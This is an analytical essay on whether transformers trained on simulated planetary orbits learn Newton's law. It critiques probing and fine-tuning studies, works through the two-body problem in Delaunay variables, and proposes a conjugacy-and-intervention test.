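In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The network read the positions of these bodies at regular intervals, with every coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values, and predicted the next positions. Its R² on new systems was above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

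They then fine-tuned the network (continued its training on a new task) to output the force on a planet. For our solar system, they supplied 1 percent of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data, to describe its predictions. Five random samples of these predictions gave five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is the planet's mass, and none resembled Newton's m₁m₂/r². When the predictions came from a simple method that received the true state, symbolic regression found Newton's formula all five times.

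The evidence does not establish Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five formulas describe the same fine-tuned network, which computes a single function, and the samples came at random from one test set. The differences between the formulas suggest that no short formula fits that function well. The simple method's success does show that the network's forces were wrong and that the regression was not the problem.

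The network may have been unable to infer the planets' masses. A planet of 0.00001 solar masses, 10 astronomical units from a Sun-like star, moves the star by only 0.0001 units, far less than the rounding of 0.014 units. But that would not explain why the network also failed in the solar-system experiment, where Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces on each planet so that its mass no longer mattered.

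A better objection is that fine-tuning changes the network. *The Observer Effect in World Models* repeats the experiment and compares full fine-tuning with a linear probe on the unmodified network. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the forces predicted by the probe had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. A linear probe on the raw input reached 0.45. Fine-tuning also weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance, apparently because every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass.

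The probe therefore found information about forces that the fine-tuning test had missed, but it did not find the whole law. Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave 1/r² plus a remainder that depends on the distance and the star's mass, whereas in Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r².

In another test, which did not involve predicting forces, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of the network, each on a different linear function of the Newtonian state (masses, relative positions and relative velocities). They found that the copies often did not give similar outputs for similar states. They argue that their method ignores differences between equivalent representations because it depends only on which states are equal. This is true of their board-game experiments but not of the orbit experiment, where "similar" means close together in Newtonian coordinates. A network could instead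 store the ellipse and a phase. Two opposite points on one ellipse would then differ only in phase, even though they are far apart in position and velocity, so the network could fail the test because of its coordinates.

### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for design choices that might explain the failure, starting with the rounding of coordinates. A transformer turns each rounded value into a vector. These vectors are random before training, so those for neighbouring positions are at first unrelated. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these vectors had an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that this prevents the network from calculating gravity, because it cannot recover distances. But a network that predicts positions so accurately must recover distances somewhere,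 and the probes in *The Observer Effect in World Models* worked best in a deep layer.

Using unrounded coordinates removed this problem, but small errors then grew quickly when the network's predictions became its next inputs. Adding random noise to the inputs during training prevented much of this growth. With the right amount of noise, unrounded coordinates gave better predictions than rounded ones for every amount of data tested.

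The simulated orbits were around a sun of fixed strength, with positions 0.2 time units apart. The quantities that linear probes recovered best depended on how many past positions the network could read. In networks that read the last 100 positions, the probes recovered the orbital ellipse's length, width and direction with an R² of about 0.998, but forces with an R² of only about 0.9. In networks that read only the last two positions, they recovered forces with an R² of 0.999 and the ellipse's properties with an R² of about 0.9. The networks with long contexts also predicted more accurately.

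Liu and colleagues call the first kind of network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. They argue that only the second has learned the mechanism behind the motion, and speculate that it would perform better in unfamiliar situations. But the ellipse and the force are both functions of the planet's position and velocity, so a network that has either description in full can calculate the other. The probes alone do not show which quantities the network uses.

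There is also a reason to expect the opposite result if the sun's strength varies. A planet's position and velocity in a plane are four numbers, and the sun's unknown strength adds a fifth. Two positions supply only four numbers, so they can't determine the sun's strength. Doubling a strength of 1 moves the next position of a planet at distance 1 by about 0.04. The network that reads two positions looks the most Newtonian, but it can't account for this change unless it receives the sun's mass separately.

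### The two-body problem in Delaunay variables

Take a planet of unit mass that moves in a plane around a sun fixed at the origin. Let μ be the sun's strength, which is the gravitational constant times its mass. In polar coordinates r and θ, the energy is

H = ½(p_r² + G²/r²) − μ/r,

where p_r is the radial velocity and G the angular momentum. Every bound orbit is an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Its size is the semi-major axis a, half of its longest diameter. Its eccentricity e is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 for a very thin ellipse. The energy of the orbit is −μ/2a.

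Charles-Eugène Delaunay introduced coordinates for such orbits in 1860, as *Andoyer construction for Hill and Delaunay variables* (2014) recounts. The two momenta are

L = √(μa) and G = L√(1 − e²).

The matching positions are both angles. One is the direction ϖ of the perihelion, the orbit's closest point to the sun. The other is a phase ℓ, which grows at a steady rate from 0 at one perihelion to 2π at the next. Since a = L²/μ, the energy becomes

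H = −μ²/(2L²).

We can use a generating function to check that this change of coordinates is canonical. Let

F(r, θ, L, G) = Gθ + ∫ p_r dr, with p_r = √(2μ/r − μ²/L² − G²/r²),

where the integral starts at the perihelion. The derivatives of F with respect to r and θ are the old momenta, p_r and G, as they should be. The derivatives with respect to L and G then give the new positions:

∂F/∂L = (μ²/L³) ∫ dr/p_r,
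∂F/∂G = θ − ∫ (G/r²) dr/p_r.

Because r′ = p_r, the first integral is the time since perihelion, so ∂F/∂L is the phase ℓ. Because θ′ = G/r², the second integral is the angle the planet has travelled since perihelion. Subtracting it from θ leaves the direction of the perihelion, ϖ. The starting point of the integrals also depends on L and G, but this adds no term to the derivatives because p_r is zero there.

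Hamilton's equations are now very simple. L, G and ϖ stay constant, and

ℓ′ = ∂H/∂L = μ²/L³ = √(μ/a³).

The period is therefore 2π√(a³/μ). If μ = 1, an orbit with a = 1 has L = 1 and a period of 2π, or about 6.28. An orbit with a = 4 has L = 2 and a period of 16π, or about 50.3. The second orbit is four times as large and takes eight times as long, as Kepler's third law requires.

Now suppose a network stores a planet's ellipse and phase, and at each step adds Δt√(μ/a³) to the phase. To output a position, it solves ℓ = u − e sin u for the angle u and calculates

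q₁ = a(cos u − e), q₂ = a√(1 − e²) sin u,

as in *Non-Collision singularities in the Planar two-Center-two-Body problem* (2013), and then turns the result through the angle ϖ. The network never calculates a force. But its dynamics are canonically equivalent to Newton's two-body problem, and the coordinate map is Delaunay's.

The equivalence covers bound orbits that all run in the same direction, except circular orbits and orbits without angular momentum. A circle has no closest point to the sun, so ϖ and ℓ are undefined. A planet without angular momentum falls into the sun, where the force is infinite. Circles are excluded because of the choice of coordinates. *New normal form approaches adapted to the Trojan problem* (2017) describes variables due to Poincaré that avoid this problem by combining the eccentricity and the direction of the perihelion into two numbers that both go to zero as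 the orbit becomes circular. This matters in practice because most planets in our solar system have nearly circular orbits. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem similarly, by probing for a vector that points to the perihelion and shrinks to zero as the orbit becomes circular.

Trained networks can come close to this arrangement. When Saltzis and Tefas trained their Hamilton–Jacobi Network on a spring, the phase recovered from the network typically advanced at a rate within 0.2 percent of the correct one.

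### Why a force probe can fail

On the ellipse-storing network, even the best linear probe for the horizontal force can explain none of its variance. This happens if the network stores a, e and the cosines and sines of ϖ and ℓ, and the test orbits have all orientations and phases equally often. For a fixed ellipse, the average force over a full period is zero because the planet's velocity returns to its starting value. The force therefore has no correlation with any function of a, e and ϖ. For a fixed phase, the force points in every direction equally often across the orientations, so it has no correlation with cos ℓ or sin ℓ either.

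The same six numbers would pass a conjugacy test exactly. A real network would probably be a less extreme case, because its last layers have to contain the predicted position, and force is almost proportional to position for nearly circular orbits of similar size. This may partly explain why the Keplerian networks still scored about 0.9 for force.

### One flow is not a law

The ellipse-storing network has the right flow for one planet and one sun. Newton's law also determines how a planet would move around a heavier sun, how two planets would disturb each other, and what would happen if another force acted. Many rules agree with Newton's law for one particular sun but disagree with it in these other cases. For example, a network that always advances the phase at the rate √(1/a³) is exactly right for μ = 1. For μ = 4 and a = 1, the true period is π, but the network's is still 2π.

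*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports a model of simulated orbits whose internal frequencies scale with orbit size *a* as *a*^(−1.4991), almost exactly Kepler's exponent of −3/2. Since every conjugacy preserves periods, this is a good check of the flow. But the fitted relation is the one for μ = 1, so it doesn't test how the model would behave with a different sun.

A network that ignores the sun's mass can still pass the conjugacy test if we fit a new coordinate map for each sun. If q(t) is an orbit around a sun of strength 1, then 2q(t) is an orbit around a sun of strength 8, with the same timing. A network that always simulates a sun of strength 1 is therefore smoothly conjugate to the motion around a sun of strength 8. Doubling all lengths and velocities multiplies every phase-space area by four, so the network also passes a canonical test that allows areas to scale by a common factor. A similar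 map exists for every other strength.

The map therefore has to stay the same for every system, or change by one rule chosen in advance. Delaunay's map needs such a rule because L = √(μa) depends on μ. The map also has to reproduce the network's activations as it processes observations of each system, and the network's own output has to give the correct positions. These requirements prevent the tester from doing the rescaling for the network.

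A network trained on many suns might still not learn that μ relates an orbit's size to its period. It could measure the two separately from a long recording. Testing it on several planets around one star can reveal this. One planet's complete orbit gives enough information to determine μ, so two positions of a second planet should then be enough to predict where that planet goes next.

Outside forces are a harder test because they change the ellipse. With μ = 1, adding a pull of 0.0148/r³ toward the sun makes the attraction at distance 1 about 1.5 percent stronger. An orbit with a = 1 and e = 0.5 then turns slowly, its perihelion moving forward by 1 percent of a full turn per orbit. After 50 orbits, the perihelion is on the opposite side of the sun, so a network that keeps ϖ constant would put the planet's farthest point about 3 units from where it should be. The two systems are also not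 topologically conjugate. Every bound orbit in the two-body problem is closed, but most orbits don't close under the additional force because the rate of turning depends on G.

### A network that updates its ellipses

These examples do not count against storing ellipses as such. A network could also learn how its ellipses change. If another force adds a term K to the energy, Hamilton's equations for the ellipse become

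L′ = −∂K/∂ℓ, G′ = −∂K/∂ϖ, ϖ′ = ∂K/∂G,

and the phase advances at the rate μ²/L³ + ∂K/∂L.

For the extra pull above, K = −0.0074/r². Averaged over an orbit, 1/r² equals μ²/(L³G), so the perihelion turns at an average rate of 0.0074μ²/(L³G²). Over one period, it moves by 0.0074/G² of a full turn, which is 0.99 percent when G² = 0.75, almost the same as the exact value.

Astronomers routinely work this way. *Regular Motions in Extra-Solar Planetary Systems* derives Delaunay variables as the starting point for calculating how planets disturb each other, and *Delaunay variables approach to the elimination of the perigee* (2013) uses them for satellites of the Earth. A network should not fail the test for using the same method. It would have learned Newton's law in other coordinates, although it would still have to calculate the planet's position to determine the strength of the outside force.

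| Test | Ellipses for one sun only | Ellipses for any sun | Ellipses that other forces can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planet, μ = 1 | pass | pass | pass |
| One planet, μ = 4 | fail | pass | pass |
| Two planets that attract each other | fail | fail | pass |

A linear force probe might fail on all three networks, so it could not distinguish them. The tests in the table can, but only if the network could have learned the relevant physics from its training data. Vafa and colleagues left out the attraction between planets, which is tiny in their simulations. A network trained on those data can learn how planets move around stars of different masses, but it could not learn from them that planets attract each other. Failing the last test would then reflect a limit of the training data, and the claim about what the network has learned should be limited to the physics those data include.

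### The full test

For a transformer trained on planets around stars of different masses, the test could run as follows.

1. Choose the state. The physical state consists of the planet's position and velocity relative to the star, together with μ. The network's full state is its window of past positions, but a layer may also contain the physical state. Pick a layer, and check that similar activations there are followed by similar activations one step later. If they are not, the layer does not contain a complete state.
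2. Fit a limited map on part of the data. Train a coordinate map h from physical states to activations, using, for example, only stars of one to two solar masses and eccentricities below 0.5. Fix the size of the map in advance. Fit the same kind of map to an untrained network and to one trained on orbits around a spring-like centre of force, which are also ellipses but all have the same period.
3. Check the residual and the invariants elsewhere. On orbits that played no part in the fitting, measure the conjugacy residual over several horizons. Then let the network run on its own predictions and measure the period for each size of orbit, the turning of the perihelion per orbit, which should be zero, and any drift in energy and angular momentum.
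4. Vary the system. Keep the map or its rule fixed, and change the star's mass. If the training data included them, add planets that attract each other and outside forces. Give the network enough past positions to detect each change.
5. Intervene on the activations through the map. Change the physical state, translate the change into activations, and check that the network predicts what the law says should happen next.

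The third step needs both kinds of measurement because a network's accuracy can improve while its conservation gets worse. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained several versions of a transformer that predicts orbits. Adding a component that compares pairs of bodies to one version reduced its mean squared position error from 0.203 to 0.063 square astronomical units, but increased the drift in its angular momentum from 0.45 to 0.61 on the paper's scale.

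### How to intervene through the map

Suppose a planet at distance 1 from a sun with μ = 1 moves at right angles to the sun's direction, at speed 1.05. Its orbit has a period of 7.39. Raising the speed to 1.10 would lengthen the period to 8.95. To test whether the network responds correctly, let x be the original state, x* the state with the higher speed, and z the network's activations. Replace z with

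z + h(x*) − h(x).

This keeps the part of the activations that the map does not account for. The network's next prediction should then be the position that follows from x*. A change of the same size in a random direction can serve as a control.

This kind of intervention works the same way whether the network stores forces or ellipses. In a network that stores ellipses, h turns the higher speed into a larger L, a new shape and a phase that advances more slowly. In a network that calculates forces, h changes the velocity. The tester needs a map that works but does not have to guess which variables the network uses.

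In a transformer, a layer can read the activations at earlier positions in the window as well as the latest one, so the intervention has to change the earlier activations too, or the network will receive information about both orbits. The network also recalculates its activations from the window at the next step, so testing a longer prediction requires repeating the intervention at every step.

Changing a single quantity in a network's activations can be misleading. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained networks to predict the next state of several physical systems and found the direction in the activations that best encodes a conserved quantity. They then replaced the value along this direction with the value from another state, the donor. For a pendulum, a linear probe recovered the energy perfectly, but the correlation between the change in the donor's energy and the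 change in the prediction was −0.01. For a planet the correlation was −0.02, although the probe explained only 80 percent of the variance in energy.

This is good evidence that a quantity can be readable from a network without influencing its next prediction. It does not show that these networks lack the law, because a planet's next position can be calculated from its position and velocity without calculating its energy. If a network stored ellipses instead, overwriting the energy should change its predictions, since the energy determines L and therefore how fast the phase advances. This test could therefore help to distinguish the two designs. But Liao and Cao note that a network may encode a quantity in several directions, in which case changing only one of them understates how much the network uses that quantity.

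They also trained a second output to predict the invariant or a closely related quantity from the same frozen activations, and found that this output depended heavily on the same direction. They take this as evidence that the training objective determines whether a network uses an invariant. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because they had trained the second output to depend on the invariant.

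### Which parts researchers have carried out

No study of networks that predict orbits or oscillators appears to have run the whole test. Kantamneni and colleagues came closest to the last step. They varied the springs, fitted a limited map and intervened through it. However, they mapped the matrix that advances the state, whereas a conjugacy test would map the state itself, and they did not check invariants over long runs. Liu and colleagues fitted linear maps for one sun and did not intervene. *The Observer Effect in World Models* tests its probe on orbits with unfamiliar parameters, but does not test whether the quantity the probe recovers evolves correctly inside the network.

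Christou and colleagues varied the system the most. They fine-tuned their networks to predict forces on familiar orbits, then doubled the star's mass without further training. In their best version, the average cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces fell from 0.54 to 0.41, where 1 means perfect agreement. As they acknowledge, the direction of the force at a given position doesn't depend on mass, so this measure doesn't test whether the predicted force doubled in strength. Adding more planets also disrupted the networks' predictions, even though the planets in these simulations did not attract each other. A network that had learned only how each planet moves around its star should have passed that test.
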